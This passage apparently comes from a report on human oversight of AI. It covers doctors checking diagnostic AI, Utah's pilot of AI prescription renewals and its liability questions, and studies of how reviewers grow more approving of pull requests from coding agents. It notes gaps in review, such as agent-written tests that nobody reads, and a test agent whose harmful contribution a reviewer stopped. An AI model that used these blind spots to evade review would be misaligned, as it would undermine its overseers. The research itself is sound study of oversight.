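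In those studies, feedback meant promptly telling participants the correct answer. The doctors in *Doctors vs. Algorithms* learned only whether a patient had recovered, which is a much noisier signal. Clinical feedback is also often noisy and slow. A radiologist who misses a breast cancer may not find out for two years.

### Trials in which AI helped

Given all this, one might expect AI assistance to harm patients. The largest trial found nothing of the kind.

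The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening with AI support. The AI system scored each mammogram for risk, sent low-risk ones to one radiologist and high-risk ones to two, and marked suspicious areas on the image. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results. Screening caught 80.5 percent of the cancers in the AI group and 73.8 percent in the control group, with the same rate of false alarms. Sánchez recounts an earlier analysis, in which screening detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without, and AI reduced the reading work by 44 percent.

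The main outcome was interval cancers, which appear after a clear screening result and before the next round. There were 82 in the AI group and 93 in the control group. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) presents this as a 12 percent reduction, but the uncertainty range runs from 35 percent fewer to 18 percent more. The trial was designed to show that AI support was not appreciably worse, and it did. It covered one country, one AI system and fairly experienced radiologists, and it did not measure deaths from breast cancer.

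Colonoscopy results are similar. In one 685-patient trial that Sánchez reviews, doctors found adenomas (growths that can turn into cancer) in 54.8 percent of patients when they used AI and 40.4 percent when they did not.

The findings of these trials and the laboratory experiments can both be right. The experiments include many AI errors and measure how often doctors catch them, while the trials measure how many cancers doctors and AI find together. Patients would still benefit even if radiologists missed most of the AI's errors, as long as the AI helped radiologists find more cancers than it led them to overlook.

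AI prompts can lead doctors to overlook cancers that the AI has missed. In a small eye-tracking study that Sánchez describes, ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service read 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. When the AI had missed the cancer, their median detection rate was 71 percent without the prompts and 39 percent with them. The researchers had deliberately included many AI errors in the test, so the drop may not be as large in a clinic.

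The workflow in MASAI was also very different from sign-off. A radiologist read every mammogram rather than approving a finished report. Marks on an image are easy to check because the radiologist can look at the spot and judge it. A second radiologist read the mammograms that were most likely to show cancer, based on their risk scores. Similarly, the housing officer would catch more errors if the software passed on the uncertain cases.

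Sánchez proposes that AI has helped more with images than with open-ended reasoning because reasoning is harder to check, since checking an answer takes much the same thought as reaching it. In a 2024 trial of 50 physicians by Goh and colleagues, the median score on written cases was 76 percent with GPT-4 and 74 percent without it. GPT-4 alone scored 92 percent.

Everett and colleagues used the same cases and scoring but changed the workflow. Their system compared the clinician's diagnoses with its own, listed where they agreed and disagreed, and criticised both. Clinicians scored 75 percent with conventional resources alone, and the two AI groups scored 7 and 10 points higher. A better workflow can apparently recover much of what the earlier physicians had left unused. Among clinicians who had answered first, consulting the AI improved the diagnosis and next steps in 36 percent of cases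 but worsened them in 8 percent.

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial in Kenya in which AI checked clinicians' work. The trial included 103 clinical officers (practitioners with a three-year diploma) and 9,691 patients in 16 clinics. For half of the officers, a language model read their notes during the consultation and raised a red alert if something looked dangerous. These officers' notes and treatment plans improved. Treatment failed for 2.2 percent of their patients and 2.0 percent of the other officers' patients, a difference that was not significant after adjustment.

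One reason may be that the officers often disregarded good advice, unlike reviewers elsewhere, who accept too much. A panel of family physicians reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated 92 percent of them definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. The officers followed the advice fully in about 20 percent of these cases and partly in 57 percent, and the panel considered 72 percent of their decisions unjustified.

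### What happens to skill

Bainbridge predicted in 1983 that people who supervise automation would lose the skills they need to supervise it. The best-known medical evidence comes from Budzyń and colleagues (2025), who studied 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres. As Sánchez reports, they compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the centres introduced it with those done without AI in the three months after. Doctors found adenomas in 28.4 percent of 795 procedures before and 22.4 percent of 648 after.

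A 6-point drop in three months is large, and perhaps suspiciously fast for skills that take years to acquire. The doctors may have kept their skills but paid less attention when the AI was off. The study also had no control group, and the patients may have differed between the two periods. Sánchez found no other direct evidence of lost skill among physicians, so the result is an early warning, and the study needs repeating.

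If the effect is real, it undermines the usual argument for keeping a doctor in charge, which is that the doctor can catch the AI's errors. Cognitive forcing did not improve accuracy, but it may still be worth the extra time because it keeps doctors making their own diagnoses.

### Would patients do better without the doctor?

In August 2026 the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors published an essay in the medical journal JAMA, *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* They argue that language models already rival or outperform physicians at taking histories, diagnosing, choosing tests, following prescribing guidelines and managing chronic disease. They add that where AI alone is consistently better than doctors alone, it is also better than the two together, and that a human who steps in to correct it "is likely to worsen rather than improve AI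 performance."

Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) relies heavily on Vaccaro and colleagues, who found that adding a person helped when people were better than the AI and hurt when the AI was better. It argues that doctors would spoil good answers because of a widespread reluctance to follow algorithms, which is strongest among experts, and because of the loss of skill. Two of the four people making this argument have a financial stake. Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, an AI company, and Vinod Khosla has invested in it and in OpenAI.

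Simple arithmetic shows why the claim is plausible. Let e be the AI's error rate, d the chance that the reviewer corrects a wrong answer, and f the chance that the reviewer overturns a right one. With review, the share of wrong answers is

e·(1 − d) + (1 − e)·f

which is lower than e only if e·d is greater than (1 − e)·f. Suppose the reviewer corrects half of the errors. If the AI is wrong in 10 percent of cases, review helps as long as the reviewer overturns fewer than 5.6 percent of right answers. If the AI is wrong in 1 percent, the limit is about 0.5 percent. The better the AI, the less there is to correct and the more there is to spoil.

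Participants in the heart-sound study were well over the limit. In the first block, the system was right 90 percent of the time and the participants 81 percent. To end up nine points less accurate than the system, they must have contradicted between one in ten and one in five of its correct recommendations.

Other trials fit less neatly:

| Study | Measure | Without AI | With AI | AI alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
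| Goh and colleagues | Median score on written cases | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Everett and colleagues | Mean score on the same cases | 75% | 82% or 85% | 87% |
| Gommers and colleagues | Cancers caught at screening | 74% | 81% | Not tested |

The 2024 trial supports Emanuel. In the 2026 trial the AI alone still had the highest score, but the difference was not statistically significant, so a good workflow may remove most of the harm without making the doctor an asset. MASAI cannot settle the question because it had no group in which AI read alone. One of its investigators, Jessie Gommers, has said that the trial does not support replacing radiologists. In *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (2026), Wang, Zhang and colleagues pooled trials of clinicians using language models and found that the combination did not always beat the AI alone, but they call the evidence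 highly uncertain.

John Whyte, who heads the American Medical Association, told Axios that physicians "have to be in the loop" and doubted that anyone with chest pain would want a language model to treat them (*Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*, 2026). He may be right about what patients want, but that doesn't show whether doctors or AI make fewer mistakes.

Ranji makes a more substantial objection in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*. Most of the evidence comes from simulated patients and measures steps such as ordering the right test, and doing better on those steps doesn't necessarily make patients healthier. Ranji cites the Kenyan trial, where the notes improved but the outcomes did not. Emanuel could cite the same trial, though, because the officers ignored so much sound advice that the trial did not test what would have happened if they had followed it. There is also some evidence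 from real patients. In a 2023 trial that the essay cites, people with diabetes who adjusted their insulin with a voice-based AI reached the right dose in a median of 15 days, against more than 56 under a physician's direction.

The essay's argument is weakest on rare errors. An average score counts every mistake equally, but overlooking a heart attack is far worse than ordering an unnecessary scan. A doctor who lowers the average could still be worth having if they catch the fatal errors. The studies are too small to show whether that happens. One of the essay's main examples is a test of 377 difficult cases. Even if an AI made no catastrophic errors in that many cases, its true rate of such errors could be as high as one in 126, by the usual 95 percent standard. Agweyu and colleagues estimate that detecting modest differences in deaths and hospital admissions would have taken more than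 100,000 patients.

The argument also holds only if the AI remains more accurate than the people reviewing it. In the last block of heart sounds, the system alone would have scored zero, while the participants still scored 58 percent. Review lowered accuracy by about 9 points while the system worked and raised it by 58 when the system failed. On those figures, review improves overall accuracy only if the system fails completely in more than about one case in eight. If it failed in one case in a hundred, review would be worthwhile only if an error avoided during a breakdown mattered over 14 times as much as one added in normal use, which might be true in some areas of medicine.

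Hospitals may need a doctor to sign off on AI diagnoses even where the doctor's review makes the results slightly worse. Epocrates, a medical reference service, points out that reimbursement has no category for care without a clinician, and that regulation and liability rules are written for care supervised by a human.

Failures in diagnostic AI are easier to detect across many patients than one patient at a time. Sánchez describes the Epic Sepsis Model, which hundreds of US hospitals used before anyone had independently evaluated it. When researchers checked it against 38,455 hospital stays, they found that it had missed two thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88 percent of its alerts were false. Clinicians had seen the alerts one patient at a time, so they could not tell what share of cases the model missed. Schlicker and colleagues argue that hospitals and developers can better detect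 such failures because they can track a system's results across all of its patients, and that they may need to share the accountability.

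## Utah's move from doctor-approved to automatic prescription renewals

In January 2026, Utah began a pilot in which an AI system made by Doctronic, a telehealth company, renews prescriptions. Doctors approve every renewal at first, but the system is later meant to issue renewals on its own, with doctors checking a sample afterwards. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) calls it the first state-approved programme in the country to let an AI system legally take part in such decisions. Because the same software would do the same job throughout, the pilot makes it unusually easy to see how responsibility changes when doctors stop approving each renewal.

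Normally only licensed professionals may prescribe. Utah can waive rules like this for a limited time through its regulatory sandbox, which tests AI products under state supervision. The terms for Doctronic are in the *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025 despite the word "draft" in the title.

### How a renewal runs

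A patient opens an account on Doctronic's website, proves their identity and uploads a photo of the pill bottle or an old label. The system matches the name and looks the patient up in Surescripts, a national network that holds records of dispensed prescriptions. If it finds a more recent prescription with a different dose, it sends the case to a doctor. Otherwise a chatbot asks what the drug is for, whether it works and whether it has side effects. It also asks about other medicines, allergies, recent illnesses and blood tests. The system then applies clinical guidelines and, if a renewal seems appropriate, prepares one for 30, 60 or 90 days.

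Doctronic's AI system may not start a new drug or change a treatment plan. A case goes to a Utah-licensed doctor if it falls outside the guidelines, the information conflicts or the patient's answers suggest a complication. Patients can ask for a doctor at any point. Pharmacists can see that a renewal came from an AI system and can refer it to a Doctronic doctor. The doctor who wrote the original prescription gets no alert, according to Managed Healthcare Executive (2026). Doctronic relies on patients to tell that doctor, although the renewal appears in Surescripts.

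The agreement covers 192 drugs, including blood-pressure tablets, antidepressants, contraceptives and blood thinners, and excludes controlled substances. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) wrote in a May 2026 memorandum that the list also leaves out injectables, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. That last exclusion can't be very strict, because the list includes the diabetes drug metformin, which the office gave in the same memorandum as an example of a drug for which recent kidney tests matter.

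### From approving every case to sampling

| | Phase one | Phase two | Phase three |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Patients | First 250 | Next 1,000 | Everyone after that |
| Renewals that doctors review | All | All | 5–10% each month |
| When they review them | Before the pharmacy gets the renewal | Afterwards | Afterwards |
| Who can stop a wrong renewal in time | Doctor or pharmacist | Pharmacist | Pharmacist |

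The agreement's figure of 250 refers to patients across all the drugs together, although some accounts describe it as prescriptions in each class of drug. Under the agreement, doctors review every renewal in phase two and start sampling only in phase three, but Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that they will sample 10 percent of cases in phase two.

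Doctronic has to show that the system is safe in one phase before it can start the next. The agreement lists what the company must measure, such as how often doctors agree with the AI, but sets no pass mark. The samples are also small. With 192 drugs, 250 patients come to about 1.3 per drug. Many patients will take the same common drugs, so some drugs could reach phase two without a doctor having reviewed a single renewal for them. Even if all 250 cases had no serious error, the true rate of serious errors could be as high as one in 83, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. After 1,250 cases without one, it could still be as high as one in 417.

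Once renewals go out before anyone reviews them, a doctor who finds a mistake can only limit the damage. Suppose that in phase three Doctronic issues 10,000 renewals a month, doctors review 5 percent of them, and one in 1,000 is seriously wrong. Ten patients a month then get a dangerous renewal, and there is a 60 percent chance that none of the ten are among the 500 cases doctors review. Over a year the doctors would see about six, which might be enough to reveal a problem with the system. Sampling is therefore useful for monitoring the system, but it gives an individual patient almost no protection. It does let doctors spend enough time on each case they review, which Cigna's medical directors apparently did not do.

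Doctronic argues for giving up full review because patients already come to harm under the current system. In *The Status Quo Is the Biggest Risk*, the company says that requiring a doctor for every renewal means accepting a permanent shortage of doctors, and that 125,000 Americans die each year because they don't take their medication as prescribed. Co-founder Matt Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that about 30 percent of this problem comes from difficulty getting a prescription. That would be around 37,500 deaths a year, though the 30 percent also includes people who can't afford the drug, whom a faster renewal would not help.

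### What the doctors' agreement shows

In May 2026, Utah published results from the pilot's first five months. The percentages below come from Fierce Healthcare and TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, and the last column converts them into cases.

| Outcome | Share | Per 1,000 requests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI recommended renewal | 72% of requests | 720 |
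| First doctor agreed | 91% of those 720 | 655 |
| Only the second doctor agreed | 6% of those 720 | 43 |
| Neither doctor agreed | 3% of those 720 | 22 |
| AI passed the case to a doctor | 28% of requests | 280 |
| Doctor agreed that this was right | 69% of those 280 | 193 |
| Doctor thought it too cautious | 31% of those 280 | 87 |

Doctors who did not approve a renewal wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, so the 22 prescriptions were not necessarily dangerous. Patients whose cases the AI passed on got a telehealth appointment, according to the state's data sheet, which Marginal Revolution's *Doc in a Box* (2026) reproduces.

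The state's figure of 97 percent counts a case as agreement if either doctor approved the renewal. But the second doctor only looked at cases that the first had not approved, so the second review could only raise the figure. If the second doctor had read every case and had also approved 91 percent, both doctors would have approved only 85 percent (91 + 91 − 97). They would have agreed with each other in 88 percent of cases, including the 3 percent that neither approved. This is consistent with the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides in which officials told the medical board that reviewers agree with the AI as often as they agree with each other.

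The results are fairly good evidence that the AI reaches the same conclusions as a doctor given the same information, but much weaker evidence that the renewals are safe, because the doctors relied on information the AI gathered. If a patient's kidneys have deteriorated and the patient doesn't know, the problem won't appear in the chatbot's notes, so the doctor who reads them won't see it either. Both will approve the renewal, and the case will count as agreement. The May memorandum lists other things that may be missing from a dispensing record, including blood-pressure readings, new diagnoses and a note that another doctor has stopped the drug.

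The reviewers also worked for Doctronic. If they saw the AI's recommendation before deciding, automation bias may have raised the agreement rate further. The sample was small, probably fewer than 250 patients, since phase one was still under way two months later. In June, the American College of Physicians (ACP) wrote to the chair of the medical board that agreement rates alone do not establish that the system is safe to use independently.

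In the state's defence, ordinary renewals often involve no more information than Doctronic uses. According to the memorandum, covering doctors commonly work through a queue of refill requests without looking closely at recent tests, and pharmacists in most states may dispense an emergency refill from the dispensing record alone. This is a fair point about whether Doctronic makes patients worse off, but it also suggests that much of the review Doctronic would replace is already nominal. By the memorandum's own account, however, missing records matter most for chronic illness, which is what the pilot covers.

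The Office considered requiring Doctronic to obtain each patient's health record or arrange a free telehealth visit, but worried that this would shut out people without a regular doctor, who make up 22 percent of adults in Utah by one estimate. It instead recommended that Doctronic offer patients both options and record why they decline.

A better test would give independent doctors the patients' full medical records and ask whether they would have renewed the same prescriptions. It would also need to track what happened to the patients. About three months in, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's web page on the pilot, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Doctronic had rated its disagreements with doctors as minor-to-moderate risk at worst. Outside testers who attacked the system found possible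 vulnerabilities. The Office had no robust evidence of benefits yet, which is unsurprising because the pilot can't show how much time automatic renewal would save while a doctor still has to approve every renewal.

### The medical board's call for a halt

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026), which advises the state on licensing doctors, learned of the pilot only after it had started. On 20 April, 11 of the board's 14 members called on the state to suspend the pilot immediately. They argued that every refill requires a clinical decision, because the dose may need to change, side effects may have appeared, or the drug may have stopped working. The board's chair, Alan Smith, gave the Associated Press the example of blood thinners, which are on the list and can become dangerous if the patient develops a stomach ulcer (Perrone, 2026, *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*).

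State officials refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), they replied that medical professionals had vetted the plan before launch, and that the pilot was already safe because a licensed doctor reviewed every renewal. That review answers an objection to phase one, but the pilot is meant to remove it, and the board was mainly worried about renewals without a doctor.

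The board's criticism had some effect. In the May memorandum, the Office proposed dropping flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, and Perrone reports that a drug of this kind has since come off the list. For three drugs that prevent blood clots, the Office proposed that the chatbot ask about signs of bleeding before every refill and refer the case to a doctor if any answer is worrying. Patients on these drugs would also have to see a doctor after about 90 days and twice a year after that. These changes would direct doctors' time to the riskiest renewals, much as the Swedish screening trial assigned a second radiologist to the riskiest mammograms.

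The state has also set up a working group with the board and started an independent review of Doctronic's data. *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (Stevens, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the state launched further pilots with outside evaluators, in areas such as acne care and physical therapy after childbirth. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) reports that two large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, have signed on.

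Doctronic's pilot was still running at the start of December 2026. Its original twelve months ended in October, so the state has presumably granted the one extension the agreement allows, which could last until October 2027. The pilot was still in phase one after seven months, and it is unclear whether it has left that phase since.

### Who answers for a wrong renewal

A doctor who signs a prescription normally answers for it. In phase one, the reviewing doctor can reject a renewal, and so has real power over the outcome, but knows little beyond what the chatbot has collected. A doctor who overlooks an obvious drug interaction in the chatbot's notes deserves some blame. It is much harder to blame a doctor for missing a kidney problem that the notes didn't mention, unless the doctor should have insisted on a blood test.

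From phase two on, no doctor approves the renewal before it reaches the pharmacy, but the renewal may still carry a doctor's name. Under the agreement, the state will not discipline a Doctronic doctor who relies on the AI "solely by being the named prescriber" and has no direct contact with the patient. Such a doctor's sign-off consists only of a name. The waiver at least keeps the doctor from becoming a moral crumple zone in disciplinary proceedings. It may not cover doctors in phase one, who do more than lend their names. Patients can still sue, because the agreement leaves all of an injured person's legal remedies in place.

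Doctronic's own terms of service, however, stated that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. In May the Office proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals, arguing that Doctronic was in effect exercising clinical judgement. In its slides for the board, the state listed updated terms that clarify liability as one of the improvements to the pilot.

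Doctronic says it has a first-of-its-kind malpractice policy that covers the AI, according to Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026). Insurance makes it more likely that a patient who wins a claim will get paid, but a court would still have to decide whether Doctronic owes patients the same duty as a doctor. Michelle Mello, a professor of health law at Stanford, told Marketplace that courts had not resolved this, mostly because nobody had yet asked them to. She also argues in *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) that the contract leaves the company's accountability for injuries unclear.

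Utah may settle the matter by statute. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) describes draft language that the Office published on 24 November 2026 for the 2027 legislative session. When a system acts before a clinician has reviewed its output, the draft would treat whoever controls the system as a health care provider who can be sued for malpractice. This would cover the developer and anyone else with the practical ability to configure or disable the system, and a patient could recover the full amount from any one of them. Sandbox agreements could not waive malpractice liability.

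Doctronic would fall under these rules from phase two, when renewals start going out before a doctor sees them. In phase one, a doctor who acted on a wrong AI output would be presumed to have met the standard of care unless the patient showed that a reasonable provider would have caught the error. The presumption would not protect the developer, so a patient harmed by an omission in the chatbot's notes would have more reason to sue Doctronic than the doctor.

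Doctors also take a legal risk when they overrule an AI system. Nonalgorithmic cites a Brown University experiment in which 652 adults read about a radiologist being sued for missing a brain bleed. When the story involved no AI, 56 percent sided with the patient. When an AI system had flagged the bleed, 73 percent did, but support fell to 49 percent when participants were told that half of the AI's flags were false alarms. In Utah, Doctronic's doctors judged 31 percent of the AI's referrals too cautious. If a doctor approves such a renewal and the patient is harmed, the AI's warning will be on record, so the doctor would want jurors to know the 31 percent figure.

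### An eye-screening device whose maker accepted liability

Liability was clearer for an earlier autonomous system. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, now called LumineticsCore, which examines photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, a complication of diabetes that can cause blindness. Staff at a primary care clinic take the photographs, and the device returns either a referral to an eye specialist or an instruction to screen again in a year. No doctor interprets the images. The maker, now called Digital Diagnostics, accepts liability for wrong results when clinics use the device as intended, and carries malpractice insurance.

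A sign-off would add little here, because most primary care doctors can't read a retinal photograph well enough to overrule the device. The maker also had stronger evidence before launch than Doctronic has now. In a trial with 900 participants, the device detected 87 percent of patients with more than mild disease and cleared 91 percent of those without it. Specialist graders used more detailed images than the device did to determine who had the disease, so the trial could reveal errors caused by missing information. Doctronic's reviewers had no more information than its chatbot did. The FDA has not authorised any AI chatbot, according to Perrone. Doctronic regards its system as part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate.

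The American Medical Association (AMA) has held since 2019 that developers of autonomous clinical AI must accept liability for system failures and misdiagnoses, by carrying insurance and in their contracts with users. Doctronic says it bought the insurance, but its terms of service disclaimed the liability, so it met only half of that standard. The AMA represents doctors, who have an interest in the developer paying. Still, the developer is the party that can test, correct and withdraw the system. Utah's draft would write a similar rule into law.

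That rule would be harder to apply to prescriptions than to eye screening. LumineticsCore answers one question from an image that an expert can review later. A harmful renewal could result from a question the chatbot failed to ask, a symptom the patient forgot to mention, or a poor choice by the original doctor. Doctronic must log every decision the system makes, so a court could find out whether the chatbot had asked about bleeding before it renewed a blood thinner. If it had asked and the patient had answered wrongly, the log alone would not show who should pay.

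## How people review code written by AI agents

The doctors who review Utah's prescription renewals see only what a chatbot collected. Programmers who review code have better information, because they can read every line of a change and run it before they approve it. Software teams commonly had a second person approve each change long before AI wrote any. GitHub, a website that hosts much of the world's open-source software, keeps a public record of who approved what, so researchers can measure how review has changed since AI agents began to submit code.

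### What a reviewer does with a pull request

A *pull request* is a proposal to change a shared body of code. It lists the lines that the author wants to add or remove, usually with a short explanation. The project's automated tests run on the changed version, and a reviewer reads the changes. The reviewer can comment on particular lines, which is called leaving *inline comments*. They can also approve the change, ask for corrections, or comment without deciding. When someone *merges* the pull request, the change becomes part of the software. A coding agent can do all of the author's work. Someone describes what they want, and the agent reads the existing code, edits it and opens the pull request.

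Tests run the code on chosen examples and compare the results with the expected ones, so they only catch errors in situations that someone thought to include. Suppose the housing department asks an agent for code that works out a family's monthly income from a payslip. The agent assumes that every payslip covers a month and writes tests that use only monthly payslips, so the code passes. But a parent who earns $1,200 every two weeks now appears to earn $1,200 a month instead of $2,600, and the city may pay support to a family that doesn't qualify. Nothing in the changed lines looks wrong, so to catch the error, a reviewer has to know that some employers pay every two weeks and notice that the code doesn't check the pay period.

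A reviewer who finds a mistake in a person's code can ask the author what they had in mind. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) analyses 3,100 blog posts and Reddit threads by programmers, with help from language models. Some complained that AI code looks so polished that reviewers relax. Others said that nobody can explain why the code is the way it is, so the reviewer has to work out its purpose.

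Those are opinions, but the worry about plausible code has some experimental support. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Singh and colleagues in which 385 developers decided whether to accept proposed revisions. Telling developers that AI had written a revision made no clear difference. But they accepted more of the wrong revisions when the code was more complex.

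### How much code AI now writes

AI writes most new code at the leading laboratories. At Google the share was 25 percent in October 2024, 50 percent by autumn 2025 and 75 percent in 2026, with human developers reviewing the code afterwards, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites Anthropic's report that its model Claude had written more than 80 percent of the code the company was merging as of May 2026, and the figure of 80 percent that Greg Brockman of OpenAI gave for his company.

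People still direct much of this work. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* reported in October 2026 that about 88 percent of code changes at Google DeepMind needed a human to steer or contribute. Anthropic, which uses a different measure, rated Claude as leading 26 percent of its research and development work in August 2026. "Leading" means that the AI completes most of a task from a general request while a person supervises, corrects its course and approves the result.

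None of these figures measures how well the approver understood the code. A person can steer an agent by describing the aim, running the result and asking for fixes, without reading the code. Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore." Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck in AI development if people can't review code as fast as Claude writes it. Outsiders cannot inspect review inside these companies, so the best measurements come from public projects.

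### Four hundred reviewers over seven months

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examines whether people check less carefully once they are used to an agent. The study covers 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests from AI agents between January and July 2025. Together they made 11,429 reviews. The researchers put each person's reviews in order, divided them into ten equal parts and pooled the results.

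| | First tenth of reviews | Last tenth of reviews |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reviews that approved the change | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Reviews that asked for corrections | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Inline comments per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| Words of comment per review | 18.6 | 13.5 |

When all reviews were pooled, the approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and inline comments fell by 22 percent. The typical reviewer changed less, because pooling gives the most weight to the busiest people, and 173 of the 400 reviewers made about three quarters of the reviews. The average reviewer's approval rate rose from 30.5 percent in the first half of their reviews to 36.6 percent in the second half. Fifty-two percent of reviewers became more approving and 28 percent became less so.

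The median time from opening a pull request to reviewing it also rose, from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. This includes time in a queue, so it doesn't mean that people read for longer. Yu and colleagues think that reviewers had growing backlogs and spent less time inspecting code. They favour habituation as the explanation, meaning that people look less closely after many approvals without trouble. Bainbridge described something similar among people who monitor reliable machines.

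Even in the last tenth, though, most reviews did not approve the change. Code reviewers therefore seem able to say no much more easily than the people who supervised the simulated drone. In one incident involving the UK AI Security Institute, a human reviewer stopped a harmful contribution from a test agent.

The approval rate is also a share of reviews, and one pull request can go through several reviews before someone approves it. If every pull request eventually got one approval, a rate of 27.9 percent would mean about 3.6 reviews per pull request, and 42.4 percent about 2.4. Reviewers could therefore have approved the same pull requests as before, after fewer rounds of correction. Fewer rounds might mean that reviewers scrutinized the code less or that it needed less correcting.

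### Did the agents just get better?

Better agents would also lead reviewers to approve more code and find less to comment on. Yu and colleagues argue that reviewers who had merely learned to trust the agents more would have kept inspecting as closely, and they take the fall in comments as a sign that reviewers inspected less closely. But comments often point out problems, so their number also depends on how many problems the code has.

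In a hypothetical example, an agent submits 100 changes, 80 of which need some correction. A reviewer checks each change once, notices the problem in 90 percent of those 80, and approves everything else.

| | At first | If the agent improves | If the reviewer relaxes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Changes that need correction | 80 | 64 | 80 |
| Chance that the reviewer notices | 90% | 90% | 72% |
| Changes approved | 28 | 42 | 42 |
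| Approved despite needing correction | 8 | 6 | 22 |

Approvals rise from 28 to 42, roughly as they did in the study, whether the agent is better or the reviewer is less careful. Slightly fewer flawed changes get through with the better agent, but nearly three times as many do with the less careful reviewer.

Yu and colleagues tried several ways of testing whether reviewers had grown used to agents or the agents had improved. They compared agent changes with human-written ones from the same projects. In January 2025, reviewers approved agent changes in 31 percent of reviews and human changes in 38 percent. By June, the approval rate was about 10 percentage points higher for agent changes than for human ones, so reviewers had not simply become more lenient about everything. This result fits either explanation equally well. The agents' changes also did not become shorter, so length does not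 explain the shift, but their quality could still have changed.

A stronger test compared the effects of date and experience. If the agents had improved, even new reviewers should have approved more of their changes in July than in January. The researchers fitted a model for each reviewer and found that approvals rose with the reviewer's experience but hardly at all with the date. This is only weak evidence against better agents as the explanation, because each reviewer's experience increases over time and half of the reviewers had 17 reviews or fewer, which makes the two effects hard to separate.

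People who had reviewed several agents became more approving of Copilot, Codex and Devin by similar amounts, between 9 and 10 points. Such similar increases would be a coincidence if each agent had improved on its own schedule. However, the comparison includes only 75 reviewer-agent pairs, and the companies updated all of these agents during 2025.

The date test also can't exclude the possibility that people learn with practice which tasks an agent handles well and how to describe them. They may then approve more as they gain experience because their requests lead to better work, even if the agents haven't changed and the reviewers are no less careful. This would apply only to reviewers who also instruct the agents, but many reviewers on GitHub do.

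In a September 2026 follow-up, *Beyond Lexical Metrics*, Yu, Liu and Zhang looked for habituation in what the reviewers wrote. They expected bored reviewers to write vaguer, more repetitive comments before starting to approve more. They analysed 10,104 inline comments from the same reviewers on four measures: variety of vocabulary, unpredictability of wording, references to specific code, and whether the comment asked a question or suggested a change. None showed a steady decline. About 73 percent of comments were constructive in the first tenth and 71 percent in the last, and the average length stayed at about 17.5 words.

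The order of events also did not fit the theory, since approval tended to change before the specificity of comments did. Individual reviewers' comments drifted from their own earlier style by more than chance would predict, but in no shared direction, and the reviewers may just have been reviewing different kinds of code.

This weakens the case for habituation but does not refute it. A reviewer who approves a change without reading it leaves no comment to analyse. If people skim most changes and comment only when they notice something, their comments could be as good as before. The follow-up also used the same 400 people and the same reviews as the first study, so it is not independent evidence that approvals rise with experience.

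Neither study measured how many errors reviewers missed. Researchers could measure this by counting the defects found after merging, or by planting errors in some of the changes, as in the heart-sound experiment. Until someone does, it is reasonable to believe that reviewers became more likely to approve changes, but not that they became worse at reviewing them.

### More review, often by the person who asked for the code

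In July 2026, Agarwal and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University reported a trend that seems to point the other way. They collected the history, up to February 2026, of 2,860 public GitHub projects that had merged or considered changes from both agents and people. In mid-2025, over half of the merged agent changes had received no human review. By February 2026 that share had fallen to roughly 12 percent, close to the steady rate of about 14 percent for human-written changes.

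Projects also seem to have chosen which changes to leave unreviewed. Among projects that merged some changes without review, nobody reviewed 25 percent of agents' bug fixes, 41 percent of their code reorganisations and 69 percent of their test changes. Users never run the tests, so leaving them unreviewed makes sense if the only concern is that a change might break the software. But if an agent wrote both the code and its tests, and nobody has read the tests, passing them is much less reassuring. In the payslip example, glancing at the tests would be one of the easier ways to notice that every payslip was monthly.

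Reviews of agent changes were fairly light. Half of these changes received no review comments, compared with 38 percent of human ones. In May 2025, agent changes took about 20 minutes to merge. By early 2026, they typically took two to three hours, while human changes took about eight.

Agarwal and colleagues also looked at who took part in each review. The share of unreviewed agent changes in the table is much higher than 12 percent because it is an average across projects for the whole period.

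| People involved in reviewing merged changes | Agent changes | Human changes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody | 34.5% | 30.5% |
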